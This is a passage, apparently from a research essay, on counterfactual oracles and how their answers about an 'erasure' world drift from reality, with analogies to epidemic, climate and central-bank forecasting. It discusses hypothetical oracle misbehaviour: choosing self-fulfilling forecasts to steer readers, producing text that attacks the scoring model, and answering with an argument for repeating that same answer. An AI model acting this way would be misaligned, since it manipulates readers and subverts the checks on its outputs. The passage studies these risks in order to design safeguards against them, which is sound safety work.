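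| Has too few long-run outcomes | Yes | Yes, and no scored erasures at any horizon |
| Learns from rival oracles' influence | Yes, if each has its own draw | Only if developers retrain it on such outcomes |

In practice, one system could be both. The forum thread proposes training on other data first and on erasures afterwards, and that training could start from a language model. On questions about the next month, frequent erasures would correct many of the model's errors about a world without its answers. On questions about the next ten years, there would probably be no scored outcome in its users' lifetimes. Its answers would then depend on what it had learned from text and much shorter erasures, including whatever that training implied about why people would stop reading its forecasts for a decade.

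## How long-run forecasts of a path not taken have held up

Nobody can yet check a ten-year answer from a counterfactual oracle, but forecasters in other fields regularly describe futures in which people do not respond to the forecast. Climate researchers project emissions without new climate policy. Central banks project inflation assuming their interest rate will not change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists projected infections under fixed assumptions about vaccination and distancing. All of them published new projections repeatedly, and their readers did respond to them.

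The path assumed in such a forecast corresponds to the erasure world. Actual events can diverge from it because readers respond to the forecast, which is the gap between the erasure world and the actual world, or because of something that would have happened even if no one had read the forecast. To an outside observer, the forecast looks wrong in both cases.

### Epidemic scenarios that lasted about five months

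The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks, usually under four scenarios. The scenarios combined two values for each of two uncertain quantities, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compares the projections with what happened.

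In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant before the projection period ended, after 22 weeks on average (median 16). The teams also took about five weeks to turn a set of scenarios into published projections, which left readers less time to use them. One further round was never published because Omicron made its scenarios outdated first.

Howerton and colleagues discarded 79 of 400 projection weeks because of unexpected variants. That leaves seven breaks in the assumptions over 321 usable weeks, or about one every 46 weeks. At that rate, a set of assumptions would have a 32% chance of holding for one year and a 10% chance of holding for two. These figures are a rough guide, since three variants caused all seven breaks. The hub has nevertheless projected two years ahead, in a June 2023 round of six scenarios described in *Redefining pandemic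 preparedness*, a workshop report.

Howerton and colleagues judged the models separately from the assumptions by keeping only the weeks before an unexpected variant took over and the scenarios closest to what had happened. In those weeks, the teams' combined projection beat a naive one in which cases stay at their current level. Its error score was 46% lower for cases, 39% lower for hospital admissions and 58% lower for deaths. It did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use more recent data, and its error score for deaths was about twice theirs. Its 95% ranges contained the true figure only about 79% of the time.

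Accuracy depended on the assumptions, but less than one might expect. Leaving out the weeks after an unexpected variant appeared gave an equal or better score in 64 of 84 comparisons, partly because those weeks were also the furthest ahead. Even with those weeks left out, the most realistic scenarios gave the best projections in only 24 of 42 cases. The scenarios for the Delta variant had its transmissibility about right, but the projections still got the timing and size of the wave wrong. Howerton and colleagues suspect that the reasons include vaccine protection fading unexpectedly fast and people becoming less careful when cases fell in early summer.

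The Delta projections were the least accurate, but they were still useful as a warning that cases would rise again. Later rounds informed the decision in September 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. The hub also projected both outcomes of decisions its readers had yet to make. For example, one round had scenarios with and without the authorisation of childhood vaccines, so some scenarios would apply whichever way the regulators decided.

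After Omicron, the modellers' rounds included hypothetical variants that could evade immunity. Howerton and colleagues counted these rounds as valid until the data ended in March 2023, but they could not test the new variant assumptions against data. These rounds may therefore have stayed valid longer partly because their assumptions were vaguer.

The 22 weeks show how soon outside events can make a fixed assumption wrong, but none of this evidence measures how fast people's use of forecasts makes the actual world diverge from the erasure world. The new variants would presumably have arrived even if nobody had read the projections. For an oracle, an unforeseen variant would be noise that affects both worlds alike. Most of the scenarios also assumed some response to the epidemic instead of none.

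### Emission baselines as policies accumulate

Climate forecasts are closer to the case of the company with the factory, because institutions have developed around them. Governments pass laws in response to warnings about emissions, and the next projection starts from a world where those laws are still in force.

Much of the argument about such forecasts concerns RCP8.5, the highest of four emission pathways that climate modellers used as shared inputs. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reports that a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies focused on it. People often called it "business as usual", as if it were likely without a concerted effort to cut emissions. Critics objected that it assumed a dramatic expansion in coal use.

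Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged people to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, disagreed. He described an earlier article by Hausfather that made a similar argument, saying business as usual would probably bring only about 3°C of warming rather than the usually cited 3 to 5°C.

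Schwalm and colleagues (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that its total carbon dioxide emissions were within 1% of the historical total, and that it also best matched the total projected to mid-century under current and stated policies.

A change in annual emissions shows up slowly in the cumulative total. Suppose a scenario has emissions of 100 units every year, and real emissions match it for ten years and then fall one unit further below it each year. In the fifteenth year, real emissions are 5% below the scenario, but the fifteen-year total is only 1% below. After another fifteen years of the same trend, the gaps are 20% and 7%. A scenario can therefore closely match the historical total even after it has started to go wrong, though the match does not show that this one had.

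The two sides also meant different things by "business as usual". TABLE's *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, a summary of the paper, explains that Schwalm and colleagues used the phrase for a future with the policies already in place, and "business as intended" for one that also included announced policies. Both futures contain whatever governments did in response to earlier projections, so they resemble an erasure world that splits off at the present question, where all the effects of earlier answers count as normal. According to the critics, RCP8.5 was originally meant to explore an unlikely future with no mitigation.

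The distance between RCP8.5 and events therefore has two parts:

actual − scenario = (actual − no policy) + (no policy − scenario)

"No policy" stands for what emissions would have been if governments had not acted. The first bracket is the effect of policy, some of which is a response to forecasts. The second is the scenario's error, such as a coal boom that would never have happened. Nobody can observe "no policy" emissions, and the figures in this dispute do not separate the two brackets. Hausfather notes that newer scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, give a broader view of what a world without future climate policy might look like, so "no policy" is better treated as a range. The climate case shows that a baseline can stay in use for years while experts disagree about whether it still fits, but it does not show how fast the gap grew.

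Schwalm and colleagues recommend RCP8.5 for studying physical risks over the next few decades, which doesn't require it to be the most likely outcome for 2100. It is a worse guide for estimating how much a new law would achieve, because a baseline that is too high makes the law look more effective than it would be.

A lower baseline may also lead readers to favor abandoning existing policies. If those policies account for part of the improvement, abandoning them would help make the lower figure false. Mann complains that a newspaper opinion piece relied on Hausfather's earlier article while dismissing the need for rapid cuts.

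Researchers responded by changing both the name and the baseline. Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) latest report had already suggested dropping the phrase "business as usual". He welcomed the change but didn't think it very substantive. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) explains that the next IPCC report would replace the old pathways with the newer set, which describes five ways societies might develop.

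### A central bank that never reacts

A central bank is the most important reader of its own projections of inflation at a constant interest rate. If a projection shows inflation rising too far, the bank raises the rate, so the rate no longer follows the path the projection assumed.

*The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2013) lists the interest rate assumptions that twelve central banks used in their forecasts. Nine had stopped assuming a constant rate, including the European Central Bank in 2006 and the Reserve Bank of Australia in 2009. Some switched to the rate path that financial markets expected, and others to the path they expected themselves. The Bank of England and Brazil's central bank published projections based on both constant and market rates, and only the Swiss National Bank used constant rates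 alone.

Galí (2010), in *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?*, explains what is wrong with the assumption. He starts from a standard model with two equations, which with his parameter values are

output = expected output next quarter − (interest rate − expected inflation)

inflation = 0.99 × expected inflation next quarter + 0.1 × output + price shock

All quantities are deviations from their normal levels. The central bank usually raises its rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. If it holds the rate fixed regardless of inflation, expectations of inflation can be self-fulfilling. People who expect more inflation see borrowing as cheap, so they spend more, and prices rise. The model then has infinitely many consistent forecasts, much as the bank in the newspaper example had three.

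A forecaster can get a single answer by specifying how the bank would behave if things went differently. Galí compares three such specifications that all keep the rate constant. The table shows their effects after a price shock that halves every quarter. Under the bank's usual behaviour, the shock would at first add one percentage point to annual inflation.

| What people believe about the bank | First quarter | One quarter later | One year later |
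|---|---|---|---|
| It follows its usual rule, and does raise the rate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| It will return to its usual rule next quarter, though it never does | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| It would react sharply if inflation plus output growth departed from last quarter's interest rate | 0.81 | 0.19 | −0.16 |
| It would react sharply to any inflation that people did not expect a quarter earlier | 0 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

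(Percentage points of annual inflation, calculated from Galí's equations. The rate is constant in every row except the first.)

After one quarter, the constant-rate projections of inflation differ by almost a percentage point and fall on both sides of normal. Galí found differences of a percentage point or more in many cases with a larger model fitted to US data. An unchanged interest rate therefore doesn't fully describe a world, because the outcome also depends on what people think the bank would do next.

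The belief in the second row also becomes harder to sustain as the horizon grows. People keep expecting the bank to return to its usual rule, and Galí points out that they should notice if it doesn't do so for long enough.

An erasure avoids part of this problem because a real random draw puts people in a world without the answer, so nobody needs to specify their expectations. But an oracle's designers still have to decide what people know. Laseen and Svensson (2009) distinguish a bank that announces a path and is believed from one that follows it in secret, surprising people each time. The same choice arises for a ten-year erasure, since managers would probably recover faster if they knew how long it would last.

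### Testing whether a hypothetical policy is believable

In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) devised a test for whether a hypothetical policy is close enough to a central bank's past behaviour to trust a forecast about it. They reason that central banks always deviate a little from their usual rule, and that people ignore ordinary deviations. But a long or large series of deviations may convince people that the bank has changed its ways. People then change their own behaviour, and a model fitted to past data stops working.

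To apply the test, a forecaster first works out the series of policy surprises that would keep the interest rate on the hypothetical path. Let e₁ to e_K be these surprises over K months, measured in standard deviations of the bank's usual surprises. Let C_s be the effect of one standard surprise on some outcome, such as prices, s months later. The test statistic is

Z* = (C₀·e_K + C₁·e_(K−1) + … + C_(K−1)·e₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_(K−1)²)

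The numerator is the total effect of the hypothetical policy on the outcome after K months. The denominator is how much the bank's ordinary surprises would typically move the outcome over the same period. If the absolute value of Z* is close to or above 2, the policy would have an effect rarely seen under the bank's usual behaviour, and the forecast is suspect. Leeper and Zha call a policy that stays well within this limit "modest".

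They applied the test to a model of the US economy and measured each effect after four years.

| Hypothetical policy | Output | Prices | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the rate at 8.20% for four years from September 1990 | −7.09 | −4.51 | 6.69 |
| Raise the rate above its actual path for four months from October 1990 | −0.69 | −1.49 | 0.04 |
| Hold the rate at 3% for four months from February 1994 | 0.12 | 0.23 | −0.02 |

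A constant rate passed easily over four months but failed badly over four years. As the economy changes, the bank's usual rule calls for a different rate, so holding it constant takes larger and larger surprises. In the first example, the surprises average 1.5 standard deviations in the third year and more than 2 in the fourth.

Even surprises of a fixed size add up. If every surprise e has the same lasting effect, the formula reduces to Z* = e·√K. Surprises of two-thirds of a standard deviation, too small for anyone to notice individually, reach the limit of 2 after nine months and 4.6 after four years. For the four-year case, Leeper and Zha's simulation gives 4.53 for prices. The gap outgrows yearly shocks when a = 1 for the same reason.

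The simulation also showed that the duration of the bank's surprises matters more than their size. The simulated people could not observe whether the bank favoured low or high money growth, so they had to infer it from the bank's actions. In one run, the bank created surprises of two-thirds of a standard deviation for 48 months. In another, it created the same total in four months, with surprises of 8 standard deviations each month. The large surprises convinced people almost at once that the bank had changed, but they returned to their earlier belief when the surprises stopped. After four years, the change in beliefs lowered output by 0.17 standard deviations in the run with large surprises and by 3.5 in the run with small ones.

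The managers' beliefs about whether forecasts will return would also depend on how long they have gone without them, which is another reason short erasures teach an oracle little about long ones.

The test can raise false alarms. When Leeper and Zha made the two kinds of bank more alike, the long series of small surprises still gave a Z* of 3.32 for output, but the change in beliefs moved output by only 0.06 standard deviations. The test can also miss a real problem if people already doubt that the bank will stick to its usual rule.

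In *Are Constant Interest Rate Forecasts Modest Policy Interventions?*, Adolfson, Laséen and colleagues (2005) applied similar tests to constant-rate forecasts for the euro area. The forecasts failed for 1998 to 2002 when the effects on all variables were considered together. They concluded that two-year forecasts of this kind were not economically meaningful in that period and that central banks should not use them to communicate with the public. They found one-year forecasts easier to defend once they allowed for shocks other than monetary policy.

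### A flawed assumption that hardly hurt accuracy

Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld found hardly any significant differences in accuracy between constant-rate forecasts and the alternatives for interest rates, inflation or growth, although one would expect constant-rate forecasts to be less accurate for the reasons above. They studied the Bank of England's forecasts for up to two years ahead and the Brazilian central bank's for up to five quarters. Both banks published constant-rate and market-rate forecasts at the same time, so the comparison did not mix different countries or periods. For the Bank of England, they also estimated what it would have forecast using its own expected path for interest rates.

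A forecast can therefore assume a path that nobody believes in and still be about as accurate as competing forecasts. This is probably because the gap was small compared with everything else that moves inflation over two years. Interest rates also take time to affect prices, so much of the bank's response would affect inflation only near the end of the forecast period or after it.

But a moderate gap could easily have gone undetected. The British sample covers eleven years, which contain only five or six separate two-year periods. A gap of half a standard deviation would raise the average squared error by 25%, which is hard to detect with so few periods. The results also don't cover ten-year forecasts at a constant rate, which neither bank published.

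### What pulled the paths apart

| Forecast | Evidence on how long the assumption held | What undermined it | What forecasters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic scenarios | 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant took over | Mainly new variants | Started new rounds and allowed for unknown variants |
| Emission baselines | Historical total within 1%, later fit disputed | Climate policy and doubtful assumptions about coal, in unknown shares | Dropped the label and offered several baselines |
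| Constant-rate projections | Modest over four months in the US, not over two years in the euro area | The bank's expected reaction | Used the path that markets or the bank expected |

Only the central banks provide fairly clean evidence about how readers respond, and their problems grew with how long the assumption had to hold, not with the number of forecasts. Each new projection started from the current interest rate, so decades of publishing did not by themselves make the next two-year projection worse. Climate policy lasts longer, and laws accumulate from one projection to the next. A baseline that leaves out all of these laws moves further from actual policy over time, while one that starts from current policy does not show what the laws achieved.

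Forecasters in all three fields updated their projections, and many central banks also included their own expected response. A bank can do this because it controls the interest rate and knows roughly how it will react. Making the same change to an oracle would mean having it predict a world in which people have read its answer, which would bring back its incentive to steer them.

Unlike an oracle, these forecasters did not learn from randomly unread cases. No central bank chooses at random whether to ignore its own projection for two years, and no government does so with climate policy. When a projection missed, the forecasters had to guess how much of the error came from people's responses and how much from the model. An oracle with plenty of scored erasures would not have to guess, so its short-run answers should describe the unread world better than these projections did. But its ten-year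 answers would almost never be scored, so its users would have to guess almost as much as the climate researchers did.

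## What an answer about the erasure world can still tell its reader

The managers who ask what their company will earn in ten years want to plan, and a wide gap between the erasure world and the actual world makes the answer nearly useless to them. But people also ask about the future for other reasons. Some want a ranking, which may stay the same even when the gap is too wide for budgeting. Others want a warning, and they hope for a large gap because they want to avoid what the oracle predicts.

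Armstrong cautioned, when he announced his contest for good questions, that a counterfactual oracle's answer "might not even mean anything real to us", since it is about a world we don't live in. The entries in *Contest* propose enough different uses to test how far that is true.

### Outcomes that reading cannot change

Reading a forecast doesn't affect whether a volcano erupts, so k is zero for a question about the eruption. The gap therefore stays at zero however many answers people read and however long the horizon. Reliance makes no difference either, because the eruption does not depend on anyone's skills. Heitzig's proposed set-valued oracle would also give a single number here, since he proves that its set shrinks to one value when the answer has no influence on the outcome.

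The wording of a question can decide whether it belongs in this group. An oracle's answer about the strength of an earthquake is an ordinary forecast, because a forecast cannot change the strength. But a forecast can change how many people die by prompting an evacuation, so the oracle's answer about deaths describes a city that nobody evacuated.

The group also shrinks as the horizon grows. The height of a river next week depends on rain, but in thirty years it will also depend on dams, which people may build because of forecasts. One contest entry proposes giving the oracle every question on the forecasting website Metaculus that will resolve before a certain date. Such a list would include some questions whose outcomes readers can influence, and users would have to separate these from the rest before trusting the answers.

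### Warnings

If the reader wants the prediction to turn out wrong, the gap between the erasure world and the actual world measures the harm that reading it prevented. Drift then changes how much harm a warning covers and when it arrives.

Suppose a flood will hit a town in ten years, a levee takes a year to build, and the town will build one as soon as a forecast predicts heavy damage. The oracle gives a forecast every January. Under joint erasure, its first forecast is heavy damage, because the town would read no other forecast in time. Under single erasure, its first forecast is almost no damage, because if that forecast went unread, the town would still read a later one and build the levee. The same reasoning applies every January until the last one that leaves time to build, when the oracle predicts heavy damage. All these answers are accurate, but the town has lost nine years in which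 it could have planned the levee properly or built its new houses elsewhere, and it will flood if the draw erases the last answer.

Joint erasure gives earlier warnings, but some of them are false. For example, the oracle may predict zero profit because managers who had lost their forecasts would panic and close the factory. Managers who still have their forecasts don't need to guard against that panic, but they can't tell from the predicted profit alone that panic is the cause.

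Other warnings will be missing from the oracle's answer. Wei Dai's entry "Plagiarize the future" suggests asking an oracle to predict the articles in a future newspaper, so that people can prepare for disasters. The entry points out that the oracle cannot predict any disaster severe enough to disable the oracle or its scoring system, and so might give a false sense of security. The oracle earns a reward only if the scoring system still works when the newspaper comes out, so its best answer leaves out such disasters.

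Asking repeatedly can help with warnings. In another entry, a political candidate asks the oracle to predict the course of a coming debate, prepares accordingly, and asks again. The candidate stops when the oracle consistently predicts a win, or when an erasure occurs. Each new question starts from a candidate who has already used the earlier answers, so the predictions keep up with the preparation. Once the oracle predicts a win, the candidate has little reason to change anything, and the debate should go much as predicted. (This assumes that the opponent isn't doing the same.)

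### Comparisons and rankings

In the version of the 26-company example where each year builds on the last, ten years of forecasts multiply every company's profit by 13.8. Under joint erasure, the oracle misses every profit by that factor but still ranks the companies correctly. If reading the forecasts instead added the same amount to each profit, the oracle would also get the differences between profits right.

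This works only if all the options respond to forecasts in the same way. Suppose investors in one company follow the oracle and investors in another ignore it. Without forecasts, the first company would earn 6 and the second 7. The oracle correctly ranks the second company higher in the erasure world, but once people read the answer, the first earns 7.8 and the second still earns 7.

Repeated use makes small differences matter. If reading the oracle's answers adds 30% a year to one company's profit and 25% to another's, the first company's profit grows 48% relative to the second's over ten years, enough to overtake it if the second started less than 48% ahead.

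A ranking can also fail because people act on it. Suppose that without a forecast, one road into a city takes 20 minutes and another takes 25, and that every 100 cars add a minute to a road's travel time. If 600 drivers read the ranking and switch from the second road to the first, the first takes 26 minutes and the second takes 19.

Armstrong's example of a comparison is choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. People commit in advance to pick two teams at random after an erasure, fund both for a year and compare the results. After making this commitment, they ask the oracle which team would beat the others most consistently. Because the teams are picked at random, the scorer can compare them without anyone following the oracle's advice.

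If the oracle names only one team, though, an erasure can test the answer only when that team is one of the two chosen at random, which has a chance of two in a million. Asking for a rating of every team would be better, because the scorer could then check the ratings of whichever two were chosen.

Reading the answer would probably help the chosen team, which might attract other donors, so reading it is more likely to widen that team's lead than to reverse it. But if funders follow the oracle every January for years, a few teams will have money and experienced staff and the rest will barely exist. The oracle will correctly rank the established teams first, but they will be ahead partly because of its earlier answers. Its ranking will still be a good guide to which team will do best next year, but it won't show whether funders were right to back those teams originally.

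People can also compare options by asking what would happen under each one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a way to reward honest predictions of this kind by training predictors in a zero-sum competition, in which one can gain only at another's expense. The paper supports the method with theory and a toy experiment, but assumes that all predictors have the same information.

### Levels and dates far ahead

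Drift does the most harm when a reader wants to know how large something will be or when it will happen. The company that starts at 6 and earns 82.7 after ten years of reading forecasts is an example of the first. For an example of the second, suppose its managers plan to build another factory once yearly profit reaches 20, and ask when that will be.

| | Year in which profit first reaches 20 |
|---|---|
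| Actual world | Fifth |
| Oracle's answer under single erasure | Sixth |
| Oracle's answer under joint erasure | Never |

(Arithmetic from the rule in which each reading raises profit by 30%.)

The error in a predicted date depends on how fast the quantity grows. If the actual value is 10% above the predicted one and both grow by 30% a year, the actual value reaches any given level about four months earlier. If both grow by 1% a year, as the population of a town might, it gets there nearly ten years earlier. Even a small gap can make the date useless when the quantity changes slowly.

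Central banks' constant-rate projections also became harder to defend as the horizon grew, so nothing in the forecasting record suggests that oracles would avoid this problem.

A ten-year answer can still help with a different decision. If the company would lose a tenth of its profit every year without forecasts, the oracle predicts 2.1 for the tenth year of a joint erasure. That figure shows how badly the company would do without the oracle, which is a good reason to keep some analysts on the staff, though it is no use for planning a factory. The managers could not rely much on the exact number, since ten-year answers would hardly ever have been scored.

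### Predicting work that people would have done

Wei Dai won the contest's $350 prize for the best question to a counterfactual oracle. One of the winning suggestions was to ask for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period if nobody read the answer. After an erasure, a machine-learning model would compare the predicted posts with those that forum readers had rated highest. People who read the answer would get the research without waiting for someone to do it.

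Even a huge gap between the erasure world and the actual world can be harmless here. Researchers who have read next month's posts won't write them again, so the actual forum will look nothing like the prediction. But if one of the predicted posts contains a valid proof, the proof is valid in both worlds. The same is true of an accurate report of a physics experiment. A post about current events may not hold in the actual world, because the events it discusses may never happen there.

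The horizon can also be short. A team could ask for one month of its work, read it, and then ask what the team would write in another month starting from there. Each answer covers only a month, so any erasure produces a scored outcome within a month. The team can still get through years of research quickly if it can absorb the results fast enough.

Other entries extend the idea to work that people would do only after an erasure. In one proposal, people commit to commissioning a book or screenplay if an erasure happens, to build public support for research on extending human life, and ask the oracle to predict the finished text. At an erasure rate of 1%, they would pay for an average of one commission per hundred questions, so if each commission costs $50,000, the average cost is $500 per question.

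These suggestions have weaknesses unrelated to drift. A participant asked what would happen if another AI wrote some of the future posts to manipulate people in the present. The reply was to use a more secure forum, such as a private one inside a research team. The original suggestion also includes the caveat that the oracle might produce text that attacks the model comparing the posts, in which case people might need a simpler measure of similarity.

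#### Questions too large to answer by hand

One participant worried that, in the entry that lets a person consult the oracle on smaller questions, the oracle might answer them in ways that make the final answer easier to predict. The entry's author suggested rewarding the oracle only when its answers to the smaller questions were also all erased, which would remove this incentive.

The objection to this was that people would then have to do the whole task by hand. If each question splits into three smaller ones, for ten levels below the original question, there are 88,573 questions in total. At an hour each, one person working full time would need about 44 years to answer them all, and would answer only about 40 if the erasure lasted a week. People in the erasure world would run out of time and money, and the oracle would correctly predict that they had no useful answer.

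The entry's author accepted the point. The author had also suggested ways to approximate a complete erasure, such as making erasures more likely with each smaller question. The objector doubted that this made sense, because it would still approximate a world with no useful answer. The objector preferred to predict what people would write after thinking normally for a while, as in the suggestion about forum posts.

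Letting the person read the smaller answers solves the problem of resources but brings back the risk of manipulation. One participant gave an extreme case in which the oracle answers every question with a convincing argument for giving that same argument as the answer. A person who reads it in reply to a smaller question repeats it as their own answer, so the oracle has predicted that answer perfectly.

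#### When the researchers stop working

At first, the objection about resources does not apply to forum posts, because people already write those without an oracle, but relying on one can erode that ability. Researchers who leave every calculation to the oracle for ten years may no longer be able to finish an ordinary paper in a month without it. The oracle would then predict an unfinished paper.

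A simple model shows how large this loss could be. Suppose that every January, the oracle predicts the work that a group of researchers would produce that year if nobody read the answer. The unit is one year of work at the group's original pace.

| What the researchers do | Total after ten years |
|---|---|
| Work without an oracle | 10 |
| Read the oracle's answers and keep working | 20 |
| Read the answers and stop working, but keep their skills | 10 |
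| Read the answers, stop working and lose 10% of their ability each year | 6.5 |

(The numbers are made up for illustration and assume that reading takes no time.)

Researchers who keep working get twice as much done, because they spend each year building on the work the oracle has just predicted for them. Those who stop working gain only free time, and if their skills fade, they end up with less research than if they had never had an oracle. They may not notice, because the predicted work gets only slightly worse each year and nobody is producing anything to compare it with.

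The same applies to the commissioned book. Someone has to be able to write it the one time in a hundred that the answer is erased, even though nobody needs a writer the rest of the time. If there are no good writers left, the oracle will predict a bad book.

The 10% could be far too high or too low, given the mixed evidence on whether people who use other AI tools lose their skills.

### Whether the answer describes the wrong world

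Heitzig objects that the answer describes the wrong world, and argues that its readers were never in a situation where nobody would read it, because they knew when they asked that they would. That goes too far for an oracle with real erasures, since its users can't know before the draw whether they will see the answer. But once they have read it, the premise that nobody did is false, and a manager planning next year's budget needs to know about the world where someone has read the answer.

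The objection is much weaker for the other uses. A town reads a flood warning to learn about an outcome it can still avoid, and a researcher can use a proof wherever it comes from. Heitzig limits his claim to outcomes that depend on what the reader comes to believe, but even then, people sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. One contest entry asks how a citizens' assembly would vote on a law if none of its members saw the prediction. A government that wants the assembly's own judgement needs this forecast, not one of how members would vote after reading the prediction.

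#### From the baseline to the self-fulfilling value

Heitzig's alternative starts with a founder who asks the oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle gave them. By picking one, the oracle would set the startup's chance of success, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use that choice for its own ends. He wants a fixed rule to select the forecast so that the oracle has no choice to make.

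Under his rule, the oracle reports a set of values instead of a single value. The set must contain every outcome that could follow if readers acted on any part of it, or on none of it, and nothing else. If several sets qualify, the oracle reports the smallest.

For the company, the set contains 6, which is the profit if people read nothing, and every value that repeated reading leads to on the way to 10.5. If the answer has to be an unbroken interval, it runs from 6 to 10.5.

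| What people read | Profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |
| The interval from 6 to 10.5 | 9.15 |

(Arithmetic from the rule in the experiment. The last row assumes that people react to an interval as they would to its midpoint.)

Heitzig proves that the interval has this form for probabilities if the reaction to forecasts has no jumps and a higher forecast never leads to a lower outcome. He also assumes that the reaction to an interval always lies within the range of reactions to the single values in it. An appendix extends the method to averages, such as an expected profit, when the outcome follows a straight line, as it does here.

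The lower end of Heitzig's interval is the baseline without information, which is also what a counterfactual oracle would answer. The interval adds an upper end to that answer, so the managers can see that reading forecasts could raise the profit to at most 10.5 but couldn't lower it.

#### What the width says about drift

If r is how much the profit rises when the forecast rises by 1, then

width of the interval = gap after one reading / (1 − r)

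For the company, r is 0.6 and the gap after one reading is 1.8, so the width is 1.8/(1 − 0.6), or 4.5. With r at 0.9 and the same gap, the width would be 18. A wide interval means that the outcome depends heavily on what people read and could move much further if they kept asking and reacting. If the width is zero, reading the baseline answer does not change the outcome.

The interval's width does not show how much of the effect carries over from one year to the next, so two companies can have the same interval this year and very different drift. After ten years of forecasts, the gap is still 1.8 for a company that starts from 6 again every January, but 76.7 for one that builds on the previous year's profit.

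An interval for the tenth year would have to include the carry-over. Heitzig's theorem covers only a single answer, but we can calculate similar end points for a series. The company earns 6 in the tenth year if nobody reads any forecasts, and about 1,600 if people read a self-fulfilling forecast every year. The actual profit of 82.7 lies in between, but so does almost any other figure the managers could have guessed. The interval correctly shows that drift can be large, but it is too wide to help them plan.

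Reliance also widens the interval by lowering its bottom end. If managers who can no longer plan alone would earn only 5 without a forecast, the interval runs from 5 to 10.5. A reader can't tell from the width alone how much of it comes from the benefit of forecasts and how much from the harm of losing them.

Warnings need a different calculation, because a higher forecast leads to a lower outcome. Suppose 600 houses in a town would flood if nobody read a forecast, and people protect 60 houses for every 100 in the forecast. A forecast of 600 leads to 240 flooded houses, a forecast of 240 leads to 456, and the values continue to alternate above and below the self-fulfilling value, 375, as they approach it. Heitzig's method for straight-line reactions gives an interval from 240 to 600, so the self-fulfilling value is inside the interval instead of at one end. The interval is 360 houses wide,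 which is the number that a single forecast of 600 would save.

Heitzig sets the baseline for the founder's startup at 40%, and repeated asking from there leads down to 10%. The smallest set under the rule therefore leaves out 80% and 90%, so the founder would not learn that a confident forecast could come true. Heitzig defends a similar omission in his interval result on the grounds that someone who starts at the baseline would not reach the omitted values. He also offers a larger set that includes every self-fulfilling value, which for this startup runs from 10% to 90%.

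### What the Scientist AI papers propose

Heitzig presents his approach as an alternative to a recommendation from the Scientist AI programme, which aims to build AI systems that predict without having goals. He credits two works with suggesting that people ask only counterfactual questions, the simplest of which assumes that the answer is deleted or has no effect. Neither work argues for that kind of question.

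*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how to block dangerous actions by an AI agent. The system weighs many theories of how the world works by how well each fits the data. To judge an action, it looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and uses the probability of harm under that theory as an upper limit on the true probability. If the limit is too high, the system rejects the action. This resembles a warning, because the predicted harm never happens if the system blocks the action. But the prediction is about what would happen if the agent took the action, rather than what would happen if nobody read an answer.

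In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a different sort of counterfactual question. During training, they would ask the system how likely an event would be if it gave a certain answer, and repeat the question for other answers. For the company, the system would have to predict a profit of 7.8 if it answered 6, and 10.5 if it answered 10.5. These questions concern worlds in which people read the answer. They hope that asking about several answers will remove any training signal about how the future turns out, and with it the incentive to pick a self-fulfilling answer.

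In their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues also treat a published answer as something set from outside. The predictor forecasts what would follow from each answer, and a separate program chooses which one to publish. If several answers would come true, the program picks one by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower risk of harm. If none would, it can pick the one that comes closest. Heitzig sees the paper as supporting his position and offers his set as a stricter rule for the program.

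So the programme, like Heitzig, aims to forecast what happens after people read the answer. The best argument for asking about the unread world is that erasures let people test the answer, whereas most answers about hypothetical forecasts go untested. If the company's forecast is 6, people can check whether the profit came to 7.8, but they never find out what it would have been after a forecast of 9. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting such hypothetical answers right is still an open problem, and Heitzig also lists it among his open questions.

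Years of use would change what each kind of system can learn. Bengio and colleagues allow the observed effects of published answers to enter the data for a later version of the predictor, though never as a reward. After thirty years, that predictor's data would include many companies whose managers read forecasts and hardly any recent ones whose managers did not. It should be good at predicting next year's budget, but it would have little evidence about how the company would cope if the forecasts stopped.

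## Ways to keep the two worlds close, and what they cost

People could close the gap completely by ignoring the oracle. The company would then earn the 6 that the oracle predicted, but nobody would gain anything from the prediction. Each practical remedy also gives up something, though less than that. Nobody is known to have tried any of them on a counterfactual oracle. The remedy researchers have worked out in most detail, a group that never receives answers, comes from medicine.

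### Short horizons and a fresh start

The simplest remedy is to ask only about the near future, and to ask again once that time arrives. Each prediction then starts from the current state of the actual world, so the two worlds have little time to diverge. For the company whose profit rises by 30% with every reading, the actual profit under joint erasure is 1.3 times the oracle's answer at a horizon of one year, 1.7 times at two years and 3.7 times at five.

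*Contest* similarly requires that the oracle run once per episode, get no further questions until the episode ends, and receive its reward by then. If the outcome is not known in time, someone has to estimate it.

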